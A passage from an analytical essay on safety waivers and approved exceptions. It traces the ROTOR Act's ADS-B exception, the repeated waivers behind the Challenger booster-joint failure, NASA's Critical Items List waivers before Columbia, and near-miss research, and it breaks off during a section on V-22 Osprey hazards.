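Congress has taken longer to settle the exception itself. In mid-November 2026, negotiators from both chambers agreed on other parts of the ROTOR Act, a safety bill, but not on its military provisions (Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a final text on December 7, which still has to become law. The bill would require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must have ADS-B Out, including military ones (Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*).

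Under the bill, routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The FAA would have a year to revise its regulations and agreements, and would then have to review the exceptions annually. Agencies that use an exception would also have their compliance reviewed every year. These terms would have required the accident flight to broadcast, but because of how its transponder was set, the requirement would have made no difference unless somebody had also checked the equipment.

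The bill would also have the GAO compare how often agencies used the exception before and after the change. The earlier figure will be hard to produce for the battalion near Washington, because the tracking data for eight of its helicopters do not show whether the Army meant to hide a flight or the transmitter was not working.

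## Renewing the same waiver before the Challenger launch

Each time an authority renews a waiver, it can check whether the original reasons still hold. NASA kept approving space shuttle flights with booster joints that did not work as designed, until a joint on Challenger's right booster leaked on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

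The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, reported later that year. Much of its chapter on the joint's history records approvals, including a waiver NASA granted in 1983 and its waivers of a launch restriction for six flights in a row from July 1985.

### A joint with a doubtful backup

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Workers at the launch site connected the cases at *field joints*, and a *nozzle joint* attached the nozzle at the bottom. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary behind it, sealed each joint, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. If the primary failed, the secondary was supposed to seal the joint.

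NASA labeled a part "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, and "1R" if a redundant part could take over. In a 1977 pressure test, the metal walls of the joint between two booster cases bent apart, which could leave the secondary O-ring too loose to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, recommended a redesign. The contractor, Thiokol, did not think the movement would cause significant problems. Ray drafted a 1979 memo calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable," and the Commission found no reply.

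NASA labeled the joint Criticality 1R in 1980, but wrote in its list of critical items that nobody knew whether the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary failed after the pressure passed 40 percent of its expected maximum. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary was not a dependable backup and changed the label to Criticality 1.

### The waiver of March 1983

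The new label put the joint in conflict with a 1977 requirement that most shuttle systems be at least fail-safe, meaning that they could suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. NASA granted a waiver rather than stop flying until it had redesigned the joint or change the requirement for everyone. Glynn Lunney, the shuttle program manager in Houston, approved the waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official in the space flight office at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, seven days before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the Commission's staff that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

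The program's requirements control board did not meet to discuss the waiver, although its representatives signed it. Lunney told the Commission that the program sometimes handled changes this way when nobody disagreed, and that he knew of no disagreement about this one. But Ray and his branch chief disputed Thiokol's measurements of how far the joint opened, which a meeting might have revealed. The two sides later agreed to settle the matter with a "referee" test, which was unfinished when Challenger launched.

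The written case for the waiver also left out the reason that persuaded Lunney. After conversations with Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, he believed that the secondary O-ring would fail to seal only when small variations in the parts' sizes added up in the worst way. He agreed at the hearing that the document did not mention this, so nobody who signed it could check how often that worst case occurred, or whether anything else, such as cold, might also keep the secondary from sealing.

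Weeks said he had relied partly on a 1980 review of the shuttle's propulsion by outside experts. The reviewers had asked for more tests of the joint, and wrote that, as they understood from a telephone conversation, a backup seal was not a requirement. Weeks was therefore waiving the requirement for a backup partly because of a review whose members thought there was no such requirement. He told the Commission that he considered the joint "to a degree redundant."

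No one could name a measure taken to compensate for the waived requirement. Lunney said that labeling a part critical sometimes led to extra tests before launch, but he could not say that it had done so here. When Rogers suggested that the waiver was just a "paper transaction," Lunney conceded that it could look that way. He had wanted a record for people to consult for years to come, but the record did not reduce the danger in the meantime.

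Even after the change was on record, several documents at Thiokol and Marshall long continued to call the joint 1R. According to a February 1985 chart for the final readiness review before a flight, hot gas had passed the primary O-rings of two field joints on the previous mission, and the risk was acceptable partly because of "redundancy." NASA's managers were citing the backup as a reason to accept damage to the primary, even though NASA had already waived the requirement for a dependable backup in this joint.

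### Erosion becomes acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch, and nobody reported this at the readiness review for the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inch. A laboratory test had shown that an O-ring would still seal with 0.095 inch cut away, and NASA approved the next flight based on that 5 percent margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, later told Mulloy at a hearing that the formula behind the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two even on the data used to build it, which Mulloy had not known.

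NASA's deputy administrator responded to the 1984 damage by ordering a formal review of the joints. It was due by May 30, 1984, but Thiokol and Marshall did not present the results until August 19, 1985. The shuttle flew eight times between those dates. As with the Navy's training plans in Japan, missing the deadline had no effect on the operation the plan was meant to make safer.

Before each launch, workers pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks, a precaution that may have made the O-ring damage worse. Because the putty could hide a leak, NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew small holes in the putty, and hot gas could shoot through them and burn the O-ring behind. As the pressure went up, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Mulloy accepted that the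 test could create such holes, but he objected that the putty and the way workers applied it had also changed. We can't tell from the figures how much each change contributed, but they are still a good reason not to treat the leak check as a compensating measure without further tests.

### One constraint, six waivers

In June 1985, engineers took apart the left nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had launched on April 29, and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inch, almost twice the predicted maximum. The secondary O-ring had held, but it had eroded by 0.032 inch.

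Mulloy imposed a *launch constraint* in July. Under a 1980 Marshall memo, an unresolved problem with a critical part was a launch constraint until Marshall had fixed it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived his own constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger. When Rogers said to him, "Okay, you put it on and you take it off," Mulloy agreed. He had consulted Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor under him and brought him the arguments for flying. Mulloy was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch, so nobody independent of that job had to approve the waivers.

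Two commissioners, Rogers and the astronaut Sally Ride, assumed that a *constraint* stopped the shuttle from flying unless something changed. To Mulloy it meant that the project had to present data at the readiness review showing whether the latest damage was within its experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. Waiving the constraint meant that managers had discussed the data and decided to fly.

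For the first of the six flights, Mulloy's main argument was that the higher test pressure NASA was now using on the nozzle joints would reveal a bad primary O-ring before launch. If the primary failed anyway, a revised calculation put the worst erosion of the secondary at 0.075 inch, and an O-ring had sealed in tests after losing 0.125 inch. These arguments had merit, and Mulloy was right to protest that NASA had done more than nothing. But the criterion in the 1980 memo was that the problem *would not occur*, and he mostly argued that the shuttle would survive it. He acknowledged that the damage might recur, and the Commission's history of O-ring damage shows that it did.

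| Flight | Launch | Nozzle joints | Field joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | July 29, 1985 | Signs of heat on a primary O-ring | No damage |
| 51-I | August 27, 1985 | Erosion | No damage |
| 51-J | October 3, 1985 | No damage | No damage |
| 61-A | October 30, 1985 | Erosion | Hot gas past two primary O-rings |
| 61-B | November 26, 1985 | Erosion; hot gas past a primary O-ring | No damage |
| 61-C | January 12, 1986 | Erosion; hot gas past a primary O-ring | Erosion |

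All of this damage was far less severe than on 51-B, and Mulloy put the erosion on 61-C at only 0.004 inch. Each safe return seemed to support the next waiver. But on two of the last three flights, hot gas again got past the primary O-ring of a nozzle joint, even though the case for flying depended on that O-ring being sound. A proper renewal of the waiver would have required an explanation of this.

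The system could still stop a launch. In 1983, after one flight returned with severe erosion of the nozzle itself, Mulloy refused to let the next one go. NASA rolled the shuttle back from the pad and replaced part of the booster, which delayed the launch by about two months. But Wear could not recall ever refusing to waive a constraint, and could not tell Ride how many he had waived.

### What senior managers knew

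Mulloy told the Commission that he had never said in the higher reviews that he had waived a launch constraint. Jesse Moore, who headed the space flight office and chaired the final review, did not know about the constraint or the waivers when he approved Challenger's flight. According to the Commission, Arnold Aldrich, Lunney's successor as program manager, did not know either, although NASA's rules on reporting problems required launch constraints to go to his level. The final review for the first of the six flights took place on July 2, eight days before the date on the constraint's record, which may excuse the omission from that review. The Commission found no mention of the constraint in the papers for any later review either.

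Senior managers knew about the erosion. At the briefing on August 19, 1985, presenters gave headquarters the history of O-ring damage and warned that the field joint lacked a good secondary seal. They also concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly if the joints passed the leak check and met two other conditions. Weeks, who had called for the briefing, was still uneasy afterwards and spoke to a senior engineer at Marshall, who reassured him. Five of the six flights took place after this briefing. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

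### A problem closed by mistake

By Challenger's launch, Marshall's records wrongly showed the O-ring problem as solved. In December 1985, Marshall was pressing Thiokol to resolve problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol suggested closing the O-ring problems, although its engineers were still testing ideas for a repair. When asked why, Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

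Wear and Mulloy testified that they had rejected the suggestion, but Wear never replied to Thiokol's letter. The staff who ran the tracking system entered a closure on December 18 and another on January 23, five days before the launch. Quality staff normally used the system to remind managers of open constraints at a readiness review, but this time they gave no reminder. Challenger flew without a written waiver of the constraint. Mulloy insisted that he had still regarded the constraint as in force and had in effect waived it.

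The error probably did not change the decision to launch. On the evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because of the cold, and their managers overruled them. Mulloy, who had argued against the engineers, told the Commission that he would have reacted the same way had the constraint still been in force. The two entries matter more as evidence of how little the constraint meant in practice, since a contractor's unanswered letter was enough to remove it from the records.

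### The joint that had no constraint

The launch constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger was lost through a field joint. Marshall had opened a separate problem report on the field joints after the erosion of February 1984, which listed "none" under launch constraints. The six waivers therefore did not apply to the joint that failed, which was covered by a single waiver from March 1983.

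Ride asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint as well. He answered that the erosion of a secondary O-ring was new and had happened only in the nozzle. Ride pointed out that NASA had relied on the same kind of analysis for both joints, so the failure of the prediction for one should have cast doubt on the other. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already being tested at the higher pressure. But that test could show only that an O-ring was able to seal before launch, not that it would follow the metal quickly enough when the joint opened in the cold.

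The field joint was also the more dangerous of the two. According to the August briefing, the secondary O-ring would seal in the nozzle joint but might not in the field joint. In July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his management that if the nozzle failure happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that people could die.

Under Marshall's own 1980 memo, the field joint problem should arguably have been a launch constraint in 1984, because the joint was Criticality 1 and the problem was unresolved. An entry in the problem report stated that more erosion was possible, then concluded from the 0.090 and 0.095 figures that the erosion was not a constraint to future launches. That conclusion fits the memo only if "the problem" meant a leak and erosion no longer counted as a problem.

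### Poor communication or precedent?

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process in which information did not reach the people who needed it. It thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if they had known all the facts. It also found that managers had accepted rising risk apparently because they "got away with it last time," which Feynman compared to Russian roulette.

Diane Vaughan, who developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this accident, at first expected to find that NASA's managers had broken rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes examining the three most controversial violations the Commission had alleged and finding that all three actions had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident was a mistake and involved no misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports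 that, in her view, the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used. The word *waive* seems to have contributed to the misunderstanding, because commissioners mistook a formal procedure for reckless disregard of requirements, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

Vaughan argues that a decision that turns out well becomes the precedent for the next one. Managers who have defended it in front of colleagues find it harder to reverse, and newcomers accept it as the way things are done. She calls the senior reviewers' dependence on the project groups *structural secrecy*, because it hid how serious the problem was even though nobody concealed it. At a hearing, one commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA's criteria for a safe flight had loosened as the erosion grew worse. Mulloy agreed, adding that the higher test pressure had also been part of the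 argument.

The record supports Vaughan's main point. Headquarters heard the history of the erosion in August 1985 and kept the shuttle flying, so better communication alone might not have stopped the launches. Lunney and Weeks both had the authority to refuse the 1983 waiver, and neither saw a reason to.

But people did not follow every rule. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the program manager's level, and Marshall did not report this one. The Commission's staff had heard of a decision around 1983 to report fewer problems to Houston, which might explain why, but Lunney did not remember it. Before a flight in early 1985, an 18-page analysis warned that low temperature made hot gas more likely to get past the O-rings, but on its way up the hierarchy it was reduced to one page that did not mention temperature.

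A renewal could have helped most with the risk from cold. The 1983 waiver was based on the dimensions of the metal parts and took no account of how rubber behaves when cold. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F as the gap opened. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Russell sent Marshall these results on August 9. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Mulloy reviewed the nozzle joint before every flight, but the 1983 waiver had no end date that would have made anyone compare it with the new results.

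## Counting all shuttle waivers together before and after Columbia

NASA granted many waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could kill the crew, including the one for Challenger's booster joint. More than 3,000 such waivers were in force when Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003. Managers had approved them one at a time, much as the FAA rules on petitions, and nobody had to decide whether the shuttle was safe enough to fly with all of them at once.

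### The Critical Items List

NASA's contractors analyzed how each functional unit of the shuttle could fail and graded each failure by its worst possible result. The two most severe grades were Criticality 1 and, for parts with a backup, 1R. NASA had used both for the booster joint. Criticality 2 and 2R covered failures that could end the mission early.

The Critical Items List contained the parts that did not meet the program's backup requirements. Some had no backup. Others had one, but the crew could not readily tell in flight whether it was working, or a single event could disable both the part and its backup.

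NASA required engineers to redesign such a part or, if that was not feasible, obtain a waiver before the shuttle could fly with it. Redesign was often impractical. The heat shield was on the list, for example, and the aluminum structure behind it could not survive reentry without it. The waiver request included a *retention rationale*, a written case for keeping the part as it was, based on its design, tests, inspections, past failures and record in service.

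According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the list had 5,396 entries in 2003, and 4,222 of them were Criticality 1 or 1R. Of those, 3,233 had waivers. More than 36 percent of the waivers, or at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board took this as a sign that NASA was not aggressively monitoring changes in risk. A waiver can remain sound if the part has not changed, but the shuttles were aging, and each flight could have taught engineers something about the waived parts.

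### The 1988 audit

Outside experts had criticized the same system 15 years earlier. On the Rogers Commission's recommendation, a committee led by retired Air Force general Alton Slay audited NASA's reassessment of the shuttle's critical items. Its report, the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), called the waiver decisions subjective, with few formal or consistent criteria. In the meetings the committee attended, nobody formally approved or rejected a waiver. If nobody was given further work after the discussion, the waiver seemed to go through, although NASA said the minutes recorded the approvals.

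The committee also thought the retention rationales were biased toward showing that a design was safe. The engineers responsible for a part usually wrote the rationale for keeping it. The booster rationale, dated December 1982, cited ten flight motors without a failure and 1,076 successful tests of Titan III rocket joints. It did not discuss how the two rockets' joints differed, the O-ring erosion on the second shuttle flight, or a failure during a burst test. Nobody updated it as more O-rings came back damaged.

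Missing data could also help an applicant. If the document contained no evidence that a condition such as cold was dangerous, reviewers could take this as a sign that it was safe, even if nobody had tested it. The committee recommended an independent evaluation of each rationale, with objective criteria for accepting or rejecting it.

Another recommendation was to rank the items by risk. NASA formally treated all Criticality 1 and 1R items alike, however likely they were to fail, because the worst result was equally bad. Yet before Challenger, Criticality 1 parts had failed 56 times on orbiters in flight without causing a disaster. The National Research Council compared the shuttle with a nuclear power plant, where analysts typically identify several million sequences of events that could melt the core, but only 20 to 50 contribute significantly to the risk and five to ten account for 90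 percent of it. If the shuttle was at all similar, managers who gave every item equal attention were giving too little to the few that contributed most to the risk.

Meanwhile, the list was growing. It had 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items before Challenger, and by November 1987 NASA estimated that it would have 4,686. The increase came from new counting rules rather than added dangerous parts. NASA had told analysts to count individual components, even identical ones, and to include pressure vessels, which they had previously left out. The main engine's pumps and turbines, for example, went from 8 items to 67. The committee worried that the public would conclude that the shuttle had become more dangerous, when NASA had made real improvements.

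This history weakens the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's argument that risk, "as represented by the number of critical items list and waivers," had grown substantially. Most of the growth since Challenger probably reflects the new counting rules, because the Board's count of 4,222 items in the top two classes was lower than the 1987 estimate. The Board's complaint about unreviewed waivers is stronger because it does not depend on how NASA defined an item.

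The 1988 audit also raised doubts about whether NASA would keep the waivers up to date. A new rule required engineers to resubmit an item if a change to the part or its analysis could affect the rationale for keeping it. Some of the staff the committee interviewed were unsure how the rule worked or did not know about it, and many seemed to regard updating the rationales as routine bookkeeping. The rule also did not require engineers to review a part that stayed the same, and the waivers, like the 1983 waiver for the booster joint, had no end date that would have required a review.

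NASA was waiving an average of two of its launch criteria, the conditions for going ahead with a countdown, at each launch. The committee recommended that most of these criteria never be waived, and that NASA list separately the criteria that could still be waived, with the circumstances that would justify a waiver and the person who could grant it.

### The engine pin in 1999

During Columbia's launch in July 1999, a pin about an inch long came loose inside a main engine and hit the nozzle, rupturing three of its 1,080 cooling tubes and causing a fuel leak. The engines used more oxygen than planned and shut down 0.15 seconds early, but the shuttle still had enough speed to reach its orbit. Damaged wiring also caused a short circuit during the flight. NASA asked a team of its own staff, contractors and military experts, led by Henry McDonald, to review the shuttle's maintenance.

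The team reported in NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) that more than 500 waivers had been in force for that flight, many since 1988. Of these, 330 waived critical-item requirements. Boards had approved the waivers earlier, so nobody presented them again at the flight readiness review. The team thought this made the risks "invisible" to the managers who decided whether to launch, and recommended reviewing all waivers before every flight.

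However, reading the waivers would not have warned anyone about the pin, because none of the 350 pages of waivers and deviations the team found for the flight dealt with it. Engineers used such pins to close off damaged or worn oxygen injectors. They had installed 212 over the life of the program, and 19 had come out during ground tests, almost always the first time the engine fired. A test firing before the flight would therefore have revealed most loose pins. The engine flew without a test firing because the program treated the pin as a standard repair, which managers did not have to review.

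The problem database did not help either, because it contained only three of the ten known occurrences of pins coming out. The team estimated that a complete record would have shown a chance of about 1 in 10, which might have persuaded somebody to test the engine first.

### Adding up small risks

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why the total can matter even if every approval is reasonable. Suppose that each of the 3,233 waived items had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on any given flight, and that the items failed independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster would be:

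1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,233 ≈ 0.032

That is about 3.2 percent, or one flight in 31. Each approval looks negligible, and no one approves the sum.

An approving authority cannot tell from a single request how small the risk should be, because that depends on how many other waivers there are. To keep the total risk at 1 in 1,000 across 3,233 waivers of equal risk, the authority would have to require about 1 in 3.2 million for each. If there were only ten waivers, 1 in 10,000 for each would be enough.

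The most misleading assumption is that the risks are equal. Suppose instead that ten items each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and the other 3,223 each had a 1 in 10 million chance. The total risk would be about 1 percent, and fixing all 3,223 low-risk items would reduce it by only about 0.03 percentage points. If the nuclear comparison is right, the shuttle was closer to this case, and the length of the list was a poor measure of the danger.

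It is also doubtful that the items fail independently, because cold weather can affect several seals at once and a maintenance error can recur across a fleet. If the chance for each item stays the same, shared causes make failures cluster on the same flights, so the chance of at least one disaster is somewhat lower than 3.2 percent. But a shared cause can also disable a part together with its backup, in which case the estimate for that item was too low. NASA's 2000 team found 76 regions of the orbiter where the wiring compromised the separation between backups. In six of them, losing the wiring in that one region would have shut down all three main engines.

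The total number of waivers also leaves out faults that are deadly only in combination. The critical items process worked upward from individual components, so it was poorly suited to finding them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, from 2001 the program no longer required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to consider the shuttle as a whole.

Finally, the 3.2 percent total would be the risk that NASA accepted by launching with the parts as they were, so the person who decides to launch needs to know it. The waivers would not have created that risk, because the parts would be just as likely to fail without them. Cancelling a waiver makes the shuttle safer only if someone then fixes the part or stops flying.

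NASA could not have replaced the invented numbers with good ones. The council had recommended in 1988 that NASA estimate the shuttle's risks numerically, but the 2000 team found that the main model was still in development. The team advised using the model mainly to rank risks and putting less weight on the absolute figures. Ranking could still have directed attention to something like the ten items in the second example.

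### From nearly 6,000 waivers to about 500

The waivers became a public issue soon after the accident. TIME's *Did NASA Waive Safety?* (2003) quoted a member of the Board who called them "a pretty deep stack." The member said many were legitimate, while others were for things NASA had learned to live with.

The Board recommended that an independent authority grant waivers, and its work also prompted the shuttle program to review the existing ones. The instructions are in the final edition of NASA's plan for returning the shuttle to flight (NASA, 2007). Each part of the program had to check the engineering case for every waiver, deviation and exception, whether the risk had gradually increased over the years, and whether any problem recurred or was getting worse. If a requirement had been waived many times for good reasons, the reviewers had to consider whether to change the requirement itself.

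By June 2005 the review had reduced the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500, as John Kelly (2005) reported in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. Many of the cancelled waivers covered parts that NASA had redesigned or no longer flew. Others were duplicates, and a single type of problem could account for hundreds of entries.

One rule from the 1970s required a waiver for every piece of flight hardware that emitted electromagnetic interference. "Even your watch emits some interference," said Wayne Hale, the program's deputy manager, in Malik's *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight* (2005). NASA retired most of these waivers and asked a panel to review new equipment, so that only hardware that increased the risk would need approval. The FAA later made a similar change for small drones.

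As the shuttle Discovery moved toward the launch pad that spring, engineers still brought Hale 25 more waivers for minor issues. One was required because an engineer had wiped a blemish off a seal with a cloth before getting approval.

Kelly wrote at the start of the article that the shuttles would fly with 90 percent fewer known problems. "90 percent fewer waivers" would have been more accurate, because cancelling a waiver for a part that is no longer on the shuttle does not change how safe the shuttle is. The published counts are also hard to reconcile.

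| Count | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | Waivers for one flight in 1999 | NASA's 2000 team |
| 3,233 | Waived items in the two most severe classes, 2003 | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| 1,672 | Waivers in critical systems at Columbia's launch, 2003 | John Kelly |
| Nearly 6,000 | All waivers before the review | John Kelly |
| 650 | The "original set" of waivers in the review | NASA's 2007 plan |
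| About 500 | Waivers left in June 2005 | John Kelly |

The trade-press article *Backstop* gave another figure, about 300 waivers on Discovery a month before its planned launch. Its figure may cover one shuttle, and Kelly's the whole program. NASA's own plan put the original set at 650 while its managers were telling reporters there were about 6,000, and that difference is harder to explain. The plan may group similar waivers or leave out whole categories.

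The critical items were probably one such category. The NASA plan describes a separate check of the Critical Items List, in which engineers re-examined only the entries that the accident had called into question and a sample of the most critical ones. Nobody could have redesigned thousands of parts in two years, so most of the 3,233 items without an adequate backup were probably still on the shuttle when Discovery launched in July 2005. If so, the fall from 6,000 to 500 is very weak evidence about the risks that the Board had counted.

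The review was still worth doing. Managers can read 500 entries before a launch but not 6,000, and obsolete entries make it harder to find the few that matter. Hale also wanted a plan for retiring each remaining safety waiver. But a single cleanup does not keep a list short or current. NASA had already purged the list once, after Challenger, and by Kelly's account most of the waivers in force in 2003 had been there since then.

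### Foam without a waiver

The main objection to treating the waiver count as a warning is that the foam problem that destroyed Columbia was not overlooked among the waivers. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit the left wing. It came from the *bipod ramp*, a wedge of foam near the struts that joined the front of the orbiter to the tank. The impact made a hole in the wing's leading edge, and hot gas entered through it during reentry.

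Each foam strike departed from the program's specifications, but engineers handled the strikes mainly as a maintenance matter. They had expected from the start to replace damaged heat tiles between flights, and NASA had budgeted time and money for it, so foam damage seemed to be the same kind of problem.

Engineers came to classify the foam strikes as "in-family," meaning within their previous experience. NASA had introduced the term after Challenger so that unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems would receive more attention, and familiar problems then received less. Engineers could apply the label without anyone having shown that the problem was safe.

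The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no paper trail of rising concern about the foam like the one the booster engineers left before Challenger. A manager who read every waiver would therefore have found nothing suggesting that the foam was an urgent problem.

NASA's safety records included some coverage of the foam. The heat shield was on the Critical Items List, and Hazard Report 37 dealt with debris strikes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged the report useless as an aid to decisions. Nobody challenged the report at the most important readiness review, which followed a serious strike in October 2002.

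In that strike, a large piece of bipod foam damaged a ring on one of the boosters. NASA had classified every earlier loss of foam from the bipod as an *in-flight anomaly*, a formal status that called for corrective action. This time managers assigned only an "action," a lower status. They first set the deadline for after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. The review for the next flight repeated earlier assessments of foam loss, and the review for Columbia's flight did not mention the October strike. After foam hit Columbia, the chair of the team managing the flight asked what the reasoning had been, and admitted in an email that it was "lousy."

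Counting foam losses from photographs could have caught the trend. The problem database understated how often foam came off because it included only the strikes that managers had declared in-flight anomalies. The Board's count from photographs showed that foam came off on most flights, and from the left bipod ramp on about 10 percent. NASA had the photographs to make the same count before the accident. That would have raised the question of why nobody had obtained relief from the requirement based on a proper analysis.

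The engine pin case supports the same conclusion. In both cases the useful number was how often the hardware failed to meet the rules, and the waivers did not contain it. An organization that counts only approved departures from its rules will miss those that its staff have classified as repairs or maintenance.

Counting waivers by age could have identified at least 1,160 that nobody had reviewed in a decade, some of which may have been based on outdated tests. But it would not have singled out the booster joint's waiver, which was less than three years old when Challenger launched.

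Even a complete count of foam strikes could have been misread, because dozens of strikes without a disaster can look like evidence that the next one will be harmless. The October 2002 piece, for example, did no serious damage to the orbiter. Only a test could show what a large piece would do to the leading edge of a wing. NASA never tested this before the accident, and the Board ran the tests afterwards.

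## Whether approved exceptions make risk seem normal

Waivers could be connected with a disaster in three ways. They may add risk directly, by letting an organization operate something it would otherwise have had to fix or stop using. They may dull people's sense of danger, so that managers accept what they would once have refused. Or they may be a symptom of unworkable rules or too few resources, which would have caused trouble even without waivers. All three can be true of the same accident, but they call for different remedies. Refusing more requests reduces the direct risk, but if people are making them because they lack money or time, they may just stop asking.

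### Direct risk and common causes

A waiver's direct effect on risk depends on what the organization would have done without it. The effect is easy to judge for Boeing's withdrawn anti-ice petition, because without the exemption no 737 MAX 7 could carry passengers until Boeing had fixed the defect. The 1983 waiver for the space shuttle's booster joint is harder to judge, because NASA had already flown the same joint on five missions. The waiver added a great deal of risk if a refusal would have grounded the shuttle until engineers redesigned the joint, but almost none if managers would simply have rewritten the requirement.

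A shortage can cause both the exceptions and the accidents, as a lack of training time probably did on the US Navy's ships in Japan. Lapsed certifications and collisions would then rise together even if no captain had ever written a mitigation plan. After 2017 the Navy both tightened approval and scheduled more time for maintenance and training, so nobody can tell from the improvement in readiness whether the approvals or the shortage had mattered more.

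### Experiments on near misses

Psychologists have run controlled experiments to test whether people worry less about a risk after seeing it taken without harm. They study *near misses*, events that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked people, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a fictional project manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had narrowly escaped failure, and some that it had failed. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

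Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change people's own choices. Students directed a rover across Mars in a computer simulation and received payoffs based on their performance. In one experiment everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article with Peter Madsen, they described a version in which a severe sandstorm was almost certain and had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. About three quarters of the players who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed drove on, compared with only 13 percent of the other players.

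It is reasonable to take some comfort from a good record. Suppose the 40 percent figure came from ten earlier storms, four of which wrecked the wheels. Three more storms without damage would lower the estimate to 4 in 13, or about 31 percent. But that drop seems too small to explain why nearly six times as many people would drive into a storm. Both groups of players also still put the risk at 40 percent. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses lower the risk people *feel* without changing the risk they calculate.

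A renewal form that asks only for an updated probability would not show that a manager was growing more comfortable with the risk with each request, because the manager could copy the same figure from one form to the next.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found the same pattern in decisions about a hurricane threatening a household, a cruise in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. It held among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazards. People who thought of the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, but those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

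Many near misses can be described either way. When one of the shuttle's nozzle joints lost its primary seal in April 1985 and the secondary held, NASA could say that the backup had worked or that the crew would have died if it had failed too. The 2012 results suggest that the description would affect what managers did next, even if they agreed on every measurement.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that the dulling effect is not inevitable. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's safety climate, coauthored by Madsen, which found that people recognized near misses more often when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project.

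These studies are fairly consistent, but most come from one small group of collaborators. Their participants risked a payoff or a hypothetical house, and the experiments varied what people knew about past outcomes, not whether an authority had approved the risk. A signature might make the effect worse, because the next reader assumes that somebody checked, or weaken it, because an applicant has to write down what could go wrong. A direct test would need at least four groups of players, with and without a history of safe storms, and with and without a signed approval to drive. If the approval made a difference only to players who also knew of the safe storms, that would be good evidence that formal relief helps make risk seem normal.

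### The Osprey's unresolved risks

In a recent case, a US military program tolerated known dangers in the V-22 Osprey for years. The Osprey, flown by the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy, tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an airplane. Four fatal accidents since 2022 have killed 20 people. On December 12, 2025, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the aircraft, and the GAO, which audits for Congress, each published a report on the program.

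The program grades the Osprey's hazards under the Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Accepting a hazard differs from waiving a requirement, but in both cases an official permits operations to continue despite a known danger.

By June 2025 the program had made 79 such assessments since 2010, and 34 were still open or being monitored. *Osprey Aircraft*, the GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), put the median age of 28 of those 34 at about nine years. The other six concerned general hazards such as bird strikes, which the program had accepted for the life of the aircraft.

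The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reported that 12 of the unresolved risks could cause a catastrophe and were expected to occur at least once per million flight hours. No other Navy aircraft had as many risks in that class. Six of the 12 had already led to 74 events in flight, three of them catastrophic.

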